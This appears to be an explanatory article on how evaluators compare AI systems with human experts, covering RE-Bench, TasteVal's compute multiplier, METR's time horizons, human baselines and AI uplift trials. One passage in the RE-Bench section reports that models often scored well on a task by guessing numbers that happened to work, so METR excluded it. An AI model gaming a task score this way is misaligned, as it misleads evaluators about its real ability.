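The AI's curve rises quickly and then flattens. The person's curve starts low, because they spend most of the first hour reading the code, and then keeps climbing. The curves cross at about seven and a half hours, so an evaluator will report that the AI is better if the test stops at four hours and that the person is better if it stops at 16.

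The choice of target score, like the choice of time limit, can change which side does better. The AI reaches 40 points in a quarter of the person's time but takes twice as long as the person to reach 60.

An AI can improve a program more than a person does for the first $1,000 and still fall behind as spending grows, because a second $1,000 may not bring the same gain. *Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026) explains this with a model based on apple picking. An AI that can find only certain kinds of improvement picks the low apples quickly, then finds little new in further runs. A person works more slowly but can also reach higher branches.

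### RE-Bench in 2024

METR measured a crossing of this kind with RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended AI research tasks. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives examples such as speeding up a kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics chip) and further training GPT-2, an old language model, to answer questions. The tasks are scored on a continuous scale, so half-finished work still earns some credit.

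The human scores come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts with professional machine learning experience. According to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), the experts were contacts of METR's staff, applicants for a research job there, and graduate students. METR matched them to tasks in their own areas and allowed them to use AI assistants.

With a two-hour budget, the best AI systems of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the AI.

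METR made the 32-hour human score by taking the best of four different experts' eight-hour results, not by having anyone work for 32 hours. It made the 16-hour score from two experts' results in the same way. It also combined short runs for the AI systems. Each DeepSeek-V3 run lasted 30 minutes, so METR took the best of two runs for a one-hour budget and the best of 16 for an eight-hour budget. Other models had runs of different lengths.

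Repetition helps when success is partly luck. If a single run has a 10% chance of finding a good solution, the chance that at least one of 16 runs finds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. But if the AI can't find the solution at all, 64 runs are no better than one. METR left one of the seven tasks out of the DeepSeek test because models often did well on it by guessing numbers that happened to work, and many guesses would have given them an unfair advantage.

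It isn't clear whether the method understates or overstates what a person could do in 32 hours. Four experts working separately can't build on each other's progress, while one person could keep building on their own. But the best of four results is also more likely to come from a very strong expert, which raises the human score.

The AI's lead at two hours may also be overstated. METR asked the experts to get a good score within two hours and the best score they could by eight. It acknowledges that this double goal may have hurt both results. An expert who had to stop after two hours would probably take shortcuts that an expert with eight hours would not.

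In later work at METR, Kwa and colleagues reduced these curves to a single cutoff, counting an AI as successful on a RE-Bench task if it reached the average score of human attempts lasting seven to nine hours. That is a reasonable definition of an eight-hour task, but in 2024 the human and AI curves crossed close to eight hours, so a pass or fail at that cutoff doesn't show the AI's large lead at two hours or its large deficit at 32 hours.

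### Where do the curves cross now?

The models in the original RE-Bench comparison are two years old. In July 2026, METR looked for the crossing point for newer models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024, so the easy improvements are mostly gone.

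METR measured human and AI effort in dollars. It estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human labor, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI's estimates of the work behind each record. It then let AI agents spend up to $10,000 each, mostly on experiments. The expenditure horizon is METR's term for the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. It was about $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8. Above that budget, hiring a person would have brought a larger improvement.

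The crossing point depends heavily on the human curve, which METR could estimate only roughly. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs $1,000 in human labor, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000.

With the newest models, the curves may not cross at all. *TasteVal* plots scores against total cost on four of its tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 consistently outscores the human experts for less money. The experts were ahead at large budgets in 2024, but on these tasks they don't catch up at any budget within the range tested.

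### TasteVal's compute multiplier

Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn published TasteVal in October 2026 to measure one part of what researchers call taste, namely how well someone designs experiments and interprets the results. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing training data and adapting a model to resist hostile prompts. The participant, a person or an AI model, only describes experiments. A separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor (GPU) and reports back, so slow programmers are at no disadvantage.

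An attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Only time when the GPU is busy counts toward the 40 hours, so participants can read and think without using up their compute. The 120-hour limit hardly mattered, since no human attempt and only 1.3% of AI attempts reached it.

The human baseline for each task is the best attempt by any of the 24 experts described earlier, who had read up on the field beforehand. At least two experts tried each task. Each model's result is its average over six runs per task, so comparing it with the best human attempt puts the models at a disadvantage.

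Even with this preparation, the experts were still getting used to the test while they took it. An automatic monitor rejected experiment descriptions that were too vague for the coding agent to follow. It rejected between five and six per human attempt, compared with about one for every two Opus 5.5 runs. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last 10 GPU hours than in the first 10. Rejected descriptions used no GPU time, so the compute limit did not penalize the experts for them, but a limit on working hours would have.

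TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU hours the model needs to reach the same score

The multiplier is the expert's time to reach a score divided by the model's time to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 GPU hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. The two rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of their final scores. For example, if the model finishes its 40 hours at a score the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The overall figure is the geometric mean of the multipliers across tasks, so a model with a multiplier of 4 on one task and 1 on another gets 2.

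This calculation can't distinguish between models that are far from the expert's level. Every model that finishes below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier, and a model that overtakes the expert gets no credit for how far ahead it finishes. *TasteVal* therefore compares each model with whichever of three references is closest to it in release date (GPT-4, the experts or Opus 5.0), then converts the result to the human scale.

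The table gives some of the results. The last column compares final scores regardless of speed, on a scale where 0 is the score of a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the score of the expert's solution.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to expert |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
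| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

A multiplier of 2.30 is equivalent to a model needing about 17 GPU hours where the expert needs 40. The interval is wide, from 9 to 35 hours, mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary greatly between them. Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the expert baseline, but GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 may not be. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average and a human attempt $9,123, about 32 times as much.

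Unlike in RE-Bench, the cutoff makes little difference here. When the researchers recalculated the results as if every attempt had stopped earlier, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for every limit from 10 GPU hours upward.

The kind of task may matter more. Participants in TasteVal get a reliable score after each experiment that produces a solution, which real research seldom offers. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts also did not try the harder version, so they might have done worse too.

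### Why do the two measures show different trends?

TasteVal's compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. For the same models on the same tasks, final scores relative to the expert have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

The shape of the curves probably explains much of the difference. Scores rise steeply early in an attempt, so a model that finishes much higher than its predecessor may have saved the equivalent of only a few GPU hours. The curve is flatter near the expert's final score, where a slightly better result corresponds to many hours. Suppose the expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that scores 11% better, finishing at 1.0, has a multiplier of 1.

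The results in the table fit this explanation. From o1 to GPT-5, the final score rose 2.4-fold, while the multiplier rose only 1.7-fold. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Opus 5.5, the final score rose 24%, but the multiplier nearly quadrupled.

If this is right, steady progress in final scores could produce some acceleration in the multiplier. The acceleration still matters to a laboratory that is short of GPUs, because it really does save compute, but it is weaker evidence that models will soon produce results far better than the experts'. Final scores may also have accelerated. The data show a possible change in the same month, but the test may have too few models to confirm it.

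### Which resource should both sides get equally?

"The same time" could mean the same elapsed time or the same hours of work. Researchers can also match money, attempts or compute, and each of these comparisons tests something different.

| Equal amounts of | Question it answers | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Who has the better result by a deadline? | Hours worked, number of AI copies, cost |
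| Working hours | Who achieves more per hour of work? | Days taken, cost |
| Money | Which is the better purchase? | Time taken |
| Attempts | Who is more likely to succeed in a given number of tries? | Length and cost of each try |
| Compute | Who makes better use of scarce hardware? | Thinking time, wages |

An AI can work all 168 hours in a week, while a person with a normal job works about 40. Comparing them over the same calendar time keeps this advantage, which is right for estimating how soon a cyberattack or a product could be ready. To compare skill, it is more useful to give both the same number of working hours, which removes the advantage.

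A budget in dollars suits a laboratory that is deciding whether to pay for researchers or for AI. Using one would also have changed the TasteVal comparison greatly, since the cost of one human attempt would pay for 32 runs of Opus 5.5, and an evaluator could keep the best of them. But a result in dollars can go out of date even when ability hasn't changed. In preliminary tests, a small software change cut the cost of running the participating model about fivefold without changing its performance.

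Matching attempts makes sense when a failure has serious consequences, such as alerting the target of an attack. If failures are harmless and easy to recognize, the cost per success is more informative. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure AI ability, calculates this as the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. An AI that succeeds 20% of the time at $10 per attempt costs $50 per success on average. The formula assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, and it leaves out the cost of checking the answers.

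Compute is the natural resource to limit in AI research, where chips are expensive and in short supply. However, TasteVal's GPU limit doesn't restrict how much a model thinks between experiments. Under the same limit, Opus 5.0 was well behind the expert at its lowest reasoning setting, with a multiplier of 0.58, and slightly ahead at its highest, with 1.29. The multiplier also applies only to experiments run one after another. A model with a multiplier of 2 finishes in half the expert's time on the same machine, but it might not match the expert in the same time with half as many machines.

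### Reporting the whole curve

A single score is enough if both curves have flattened by the time the test ends. Otherwise, researchers should report human and AI scores at several budgets, preferably for more than one resource, as TasteVal does with GPU hours and dollars. Readers can then find the budget that matches their question, such as two hours for a company with a deadline that short or a month for a government worried about a month-long attack.

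The point where the curves cross can summarize them in one number only while each side is ahead at some budgets. METR points out that once the AI is ahead at every budget, it is still useful to report the ratio of the resources each side needs to reach a fixed score. TasteVal's multiplier is such a ratio, calculated from GPU hours.

People plan their work around the time they have, so scoring a long attempt every hour may not give an accurate learning curve. A person's score two hours into an eight-hour attempt may be lower than it would be with a two-hour limit. METR recommends telling both people and AI systems their budget and how they will be scored. The cleanest design would give separate groups different time limits, but it needs many more participants. With fewer participants, researchers could add one group with the shortest limit and check whether its scores match those recorded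 at the same point in the longer attempts.

Researchers also need to recheck the solutions along the curve. A plot of the best score so far can never go down, so lucky measurements look like progress. In the NanoGPT test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve as they spent more money, but when METR measured their final programs again, neither was faster than its starting program.

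## What does a score in human hours mean?

RE-Bench and TasteVal give people and AI systems the same work and compare the results. METR's time horizon instead uses people's times to measure how long each task is, and the AI gets a score in those units, such as "four hours". The calculation does not include the AI's own working time.

### From stopwatch to horizon

METR first pays professionals to attempt a task and times them. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for three times is the cube root of their product. Suppose four contractors try to repair a program. Three succeed, in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and the fourth gives up after four hours. The geometric mean of the three successful times is 60 minutes, so this counts as a one-hour task. The ordinary average is 70 minutes because the slowest success raises it. METR estimates that ordinary averages would be about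 25% higher across the real tasks.

Next, the AI attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve that predicts success from human time:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. METR estimates h and β separately for each AI. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

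If an AI succeeds on 80% of its attempts at one-hour tasks, 50% at four-hour tasks and 20% at 16-hour tasks, a curve with h = 4 hours and β = 1 fits these results exactly. For a one-hour task, log 4 − log 1 is 1.39 (in natural logarithms), and σ(1.39) is 0.8. Real results don't fit as neatly, so a program searches for the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It also gives less weight to each task from a large family, so 16 versions of the same puzzle count only as much as four unrelated tasks.

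The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is one hour for this AI. The ratio between the two horizons is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. In their 2025 results, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3.

### What a four-hour horizon does not mean

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI can run without help. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so this AI might finish a four-hour task in under an hour.

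A model can succeed at very different rates on tasks that take people about the same time, so a four-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every four-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who repeatedly gives it the same kind of job may therefore see it succeed nearly every time or hardly ever.

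Many short tasks don't add up to one long task. METR treats 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

An employer can't safely hand over every job shorter than the horizon either. METR points out that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the example curve, the AI is that reliable only on tasks of about five minutes or less. For a real model, that figure would be a guess, because METR has too few tasks to measure such high reliability. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model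 could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

The number also applies only to the kinds of work tested, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work, METR found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. One of its researchers estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

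### Speed bonuses, quitting and failed attempts

METR asks its contractors to finish as quickly as possible and has paid them bonuses for speed. A professional in a hurry probably takes less time than on an ordinary working day, which makes the task look shorter and lowers the AI's horizon. METR thinks the contractors' lack of context, described earlier, has a larger effect in the other direction.

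Failed attempts are a larger problem because there are so many of them. In the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts (51%) succeeded on tasks that take people at least a minute, compared with 236 of 249 on tasks that take seconds. METR uses only successful times, so it leaves out almost half of the human attempts on the longer tasks.

METR's reason is that contractors' failures were often unrelated to the task's difficulty. Contractors could earn more by abandoning a hard task and starting another. If someone leaves after 20 minutes for better-paid work, we learn only that they had not finished by then.

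A method called survival analysis can use this partial information. Medical researchers use it when a patient leaves a trial early, because they know the patient survived at least until that date. In the example, the fourth contractor had not finished after four hours. Even if we count this person as succeeding at four hours, the geometric mean rises from 60 to 85 minutes. The AI's horizon would rise too, because the tasks it completed would count as longer.

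Researchers can also fit the same curve to the contractors' successes and failures, as they do for an AI, which gives the contractors a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours. Their horizon can be this short even though their own times define the four-hour and eight-hour tasks, because those times come only from the people who finished, and on long tasks many did not. METR considers 1.5 hours artificially low, because its pay rules rewarded quitting and some failures had little to do with skill. An AI with a four-hour horizon was more reliable on four-hour tasks than these contractors were under these rules, but it might not be more reliable than the same people if they had a strong reason to keep going.

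### Where would the human and AI curves cross?

The low human horizon has prompted a proposal to compare the human and AI success curves directly. Evaluators would find the task length at which people and the AI are equally reliable, rather than the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. This avoids the arbitrary choice of 50% and judges people and the AI by the same rule for success and failure.

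If A stands for the AI and H for the humans, the curves cross at

log t = (β_A log h_A − β_H log h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

The table shows where the curve for the AI in the example, which has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 1, would cross the human curve for several made-up human horizons and two human slopes. In each case, the AI is more reliable than people on tasks shorter than the crossing point and less reliable on longer ones.

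| Human 50% horizon | Crossing point if human slope is 0.5 | Crossing point if human slope is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 10.7 hours | 76 hours |
| 3 hours | 5.3 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 6 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.2 hours |

The result depends heavily on who the baseliners are. If stronger or better-motivated people had a horizon of three hours instead of 1.5, the crossing point would be half as long in one column and an eighth as long in the other. The effect grows as the slopes get closer, and if the slopes are equal the curves never cross. The table also doesn't account for stronger people finishing faster, which would change the task lengths.

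A crossing point would also exaggerate progress. With a human slope of 0.5, each doubling of the AI's horizon multiplies the crossing point by four. The crossing point would be a better thing to measure than the ordinary horizon, but it depends on human failure rates, which METR has good reason to distrust. Before using it, evaluators would need to pay people to keep trying.

### Guessed times and noisy times

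For some tasks METR has no usable human time, because nobody attempted them or nobody succeeded. In the original study, researchers estimated the times for 21 of 169 tasks. METR later expanded the suite to 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of these, or about 66, rely on an expert's estimate instead of measured times. These are mostly the longer tasks, which now matter most for scoring the best models.

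In a note on its modeling choices, METR (2026) estimates that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimated times fall within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could easily take two hours or 32. Averaging measured times reduces the error, and METR estimates that the mean of two successful attempts should be within about a factor of two of the true length 80% of the time.

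These errors don't cancel out, because a task whose time is overestimated is more likely to end up among the longest. A strong model that completes such a task gets credit for too many hours. METR's rough correction lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though anything from no change to a 60% reduction is plausible. Capping task times at eight hours lowers recent horizons by only 10% to 15%, so the high scores don't depend on a few extremely long estimates.

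The way the curve is fitted can also lower a model's 50% horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but it occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. Under the formula, failures on very short tasks are extremely unlikely, so even a few of them flatten the whole curve, which raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

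According to METR, task selection matters more than any of these choices and often leaves a model's horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from about 12 hours to just over seven. The model had done very well on a handful of public RE-Bench tasks, which Anthropic told METR it had not trained on. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

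### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, the same for all the AI systems, and let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Their model predicted the AI systems' results better than METR's did on data not used for fitting.

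The curve is close to METR's straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for an AI. An AI can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so a small improvement in ability could have raised a successor's horizon most of the way to 30 minutes.

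On short tasks, contractors spend a large share of their time reading instructions, which may explain part of the flat stretch. Reading adds minutes to a person's time but probably makes little difference to an AI's chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their results mean that a doubling at one point on the scale can represent a much larger gain in ability than a doubling at another.

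Variation in difficulty between tasks of the same length also affects the 80% horizon. Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly ten times. METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but some tasks are much harder, and these lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. In METR's own check, however, most of the alternative curves raised recent 80% horizons, in some cases by as much as 100%. Because reasonable methods disagree even about whether METR's 80% horizons are too high or too low, claims based on them need much more caution than claims based on 50% horizons.

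### Why the trend is sturdier than the number

METR's calculation treats the human times in its data as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) included the uncertainty in these times when estimating the horizons and the trend, which widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

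The largest effect came from a systematic error in the human times. People differ greatly in how long they take on the same task, and METR might have recruited unusually fast or slow ones. An error as large as the typical spread between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A four-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 1.7 to 9.2 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This follows from the formula, because doubling every human time would also double every horizon. A rise from one hour to four would become a rise from two hours to eight, which is still two doublings in the same period.

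This protection fails if the error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler points out that this could happen if stronger baseliners took the harder tasks, and the public data can't rule that out. Suppose the people who did the short tasks would have needed twice as long on the long ones. By their standard, a model that appears to have gone from one hour to eight would have gone from one hour to 16, which is four doublings instead of three.

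METR has argued that such errors matter little to the long-run trend, because its tasks span a range of roughly 10,000 to one, or about 13 doublings. An extra doubling at the top changes that trend only slightly, but it is a large share of a recent acceleration that spans only three. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, similarly warned that because most of the longer tasks have no measured times, a systematic error in the estimates could make the 2025 speed-up look larger or smaller than it was.

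### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR's task suite had too few difficult tasks for the best models. Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026) had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but none took more than 30 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cautioned against taking that estimate literally because the suite had few very long tasks and their times were guessed more often than those of shorter tasks. In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

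METR's new suite, released on November 20 and described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that would take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year. The original estimate, based on models from 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold a year.

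Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so "a work week" is largely a judgment about how long people would take. Having several people each spend a week on every task would be expensive, and some would give up. If these estimates are as noisy as METR's earlier ones, a task rated at 40 hours could take anywhere from 10 to 160. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate long projects would not. Timing people on even a few of the week-long tasks would show whether the estimators have this tendency.

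Errors in timing human work still can't easily explain the progress. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40. The November result is close to 40 hours. The task suites differ, but a model that completes a varied set of large projects is much more capable than one that completes hour-long tasks, whatever the exact number of hours.

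### Work that no program can grade

Automatic scoring works well for code that must pass a test, but much of AI research depends on judgment, such as deciding which question is worth studying. METR therefore included some tasks that need human graders. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged that none would be useful in their own research. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

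Models are improving at this kind of work too. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". METR has only a few judgment tasks, so it can't yet say how fast this ability is growing. There is also no obvious way to convert the ability into hours. A person may have a useful research idea in ten minutes or fail to have one in a month, so completion time is a poor measure of how hard the task is.

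A similar gap appears in data from AI companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for internal tasks with those implied by METR's earlier chart. The internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. The chart implied horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

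The comparison is rough. Naam had no METR measurements for these models and extrapolated them from a general index of benchmark scores. The 80% horizon is also the less reliable of METR's two measures and is very sensitive to requests that nobody could fulfill. If one in five requests from staff lacked essential information, even a perfect model would have no meaningful 80% horizon. But a difference of more than thirtyfold is too large to ignore, and it fits OpenAI's report that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on those in METR's original suite. A horizon of a week on self-contained projects with checkable answers is good evidence of how an AI will perform on similar projects, but weak evidence that it could take over a researcher's work for a week.

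## Which tools should the humans have?

How long a task takes people also depends on their tools. A bug that takes a programmer four hours to fix with a search engine and a code editor might take one hour with an AI assistant. Under METR's method, this could count as a four-hour or a one-hour task, depending on which tools the contractors were allowed to use.

### Four sets of tools

Researchers can have people work without aids, with the internet and ordinary professional software, with an earlier AI model, or with the best current AI. Suppose the best current AI alone scores 70 out of 100 on a programming test, and equally skilled groups of programmers each take the same test under one of these conditions.

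| Tools the people may use | Human score | AI alone, at 70 | Claim the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | Ahead | The AI can do more than people can from memory |
| Internet and professional software | 60 | Ahead | The AI outperforms professionals as they worked before AI assistants |
| An earlier AI model | 68 | Ahead | The AI outperforms people who have the previous generation of AI |
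| The best current AI | 80 | Behind | The AI does as well without a person as with one |

The AI's score is twice the human score in the first row and ten points below it in the last. Both results are correct, but people would describe only the first as superhuman programming.

Testing people without aids allows a fair comparison with a model that also has no tools, but it is a poor guide to professional work because few people do their jobs from memory.

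The second condition is the natural starting point for asking whether AI makes something newly possible. It has become harder to set up because search engines now often show AI-written summaries above their ordinary results. A control group with "internet access" in 2026 may therefore get some AI help unless the researchers block it.

Giving people an earlier model shows what a new release adds. In the example, the best current AI raises the programmers' score by 12 points compared with the earlier model, 20 compared with the internet and 45 compared with no aids. A developer could report any of these as the model's uplift. Reporting only the smallest figure can mislead, because five releases that each add five points add 25 in total.

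The last condition shows whether a person still contributes anything. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a proposal for cheap experiments on people who work with AI, calls the difference between a person with AI and the AI alone the "cyborg gap". Here the gap is ten points. If it were zero, keeping a person involved would not improve an employer's results on such tasks. The gap could even be negative if people override correct answers more often than they catch mistakes.

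### AI help in a "human-only" baseline

METR's time-horizon data combine human attempts made under two rules about AI use. On HCAST, a set of software tasks that supplied 97 of those in the original study, METR excluded attempts in which people had used disallowed AI tools. On RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks described earlier, participants could use AI assistants.

AI help affects the two sets differently because of how Kwa and colleagues scored them. On HCAST, undetected help would shorten people's times and make the tasks look shorter. On RE-Bench, it would raise the average human score, which is the pass mark. Either way, the AI being tested would look less capable than if the people had worked alone. RE-Bench has only seven tasks, but they are among the longest in the study, so they matter most for the strongest models.

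Undisclosed AI use can distort a baseline even if most people follow the rules. Suppose a task takes four hours without AI and one hour with it, and three of ten participants secretly use AI. The geometric mean of the recorded times is about 2.6 hours, so the researchers would understate the length of the task by a third.

Excluding the three attempts helps but may not fix the problem, since people are more likely to turn to AI when they are stuck. The seven remaining attempts have a geometric mean of four hours. If the other three would have taken eight hours each without AI, the geometric mean for all ten would be about 4.9 hours.

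Screen recordings make it easier to catch participants who use AI when it isn't allowed. A reviewer may see a chatbot window, or a long block of code appear all at once. But a recording doesn't show a phone beside the keyboard, and a person can retype an AI's answer in their own words. A supervised room is more reliable but costs more and rules out most remote workers.

Some people also break the rule without realizing it. For example, they may not think of a code editor's automatic suggestions as AI. Researchers need to say which features they forbid and switch them off where they can. They could also ask all participants about AI use afterwards and promise full pay whatever the answer, because people who would lose money by admitting it have a reason to lie. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report how the test given to people differed from the one given to the AI, and that description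 should include the rules on AI assistance.

### Using AI takes practice

A person who starts using an AI assistant has to learn which jobs to give it, how to describe them and how carefully to check the results. Suppose a programmer takes 60 minutes per task without AI. With AI, the first task takes 75 minutes, and practice gradually brings the time down toward a floor of 25 minutes. Each doubling of the number of tasks completed cuts the time above that floor by 20%.

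| Task completed with AI | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 8th | 32nd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 75 | 65 | 57 | 51 | 41 |

A trial that gave this person two tasks with AI would measure a 17% slowdown. If the trial began after 31 practice tasks, it would measure a time saving of about 31% with the same model.

A veteran programmer can be a beginner with AI agents, so years in a profession don't show where someone is on this curve. In a survey of technical workers' AI use, METR (2026) asked separately how long people had been programming, how long they had used language models for it, and how long they had used AI agents. New models and tools can also change which habits work best, so people may have to repeat some of the learning.

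### METR's 2025 trial

The choice of tools became a central question about METR's randomized trial of early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on open-source projects (software whose code is public) that they already knew well. They listed tasks they intended to do anyway, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant.

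Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), which surprised both the researchers and the developers, Fortune reported. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them about 20%. Their error is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

Critics objected that the trial had mostly tested beginners, who were still near the start of a learning curve. Nearly all the developers had used language models before, but fewer than half had used the Cursor editor. The one participant with more than 50 hours of experience in it did work faster with AI.

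METR's analysis found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of Cursor use. That makes a quick learning effect unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a slow one or a long plateau. The one experienced user is weak evidence for either side, because they may have been unusually good with AI from the start or kept using Cursor because it suited their work.

The developers were also extremely well practiced at working without AI. They had worked on their projects for about five years on average, so they knew the code far better than any assistant did. The trial is good evidence of how early-2025 tools affected people in that position, but it doesn't show how the same tools would have affected a newcomer to the code or someone with a year of practice using them. RE-Bench participants, for example, were working on unfamiliar problems, where even the weaker assistants of 2024 may have helped.

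### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

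Both intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish that AI helped. The change among the returning developers has several possible causes. The tools had improved, the developers had probably practiced more with them, and the ten who came back may differ from the six who did not.

METR considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI harder to accept.

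One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Omitting a few such tasks can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours without AI and 1.9 with it, and two that take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of 66%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured saving will be 5%.

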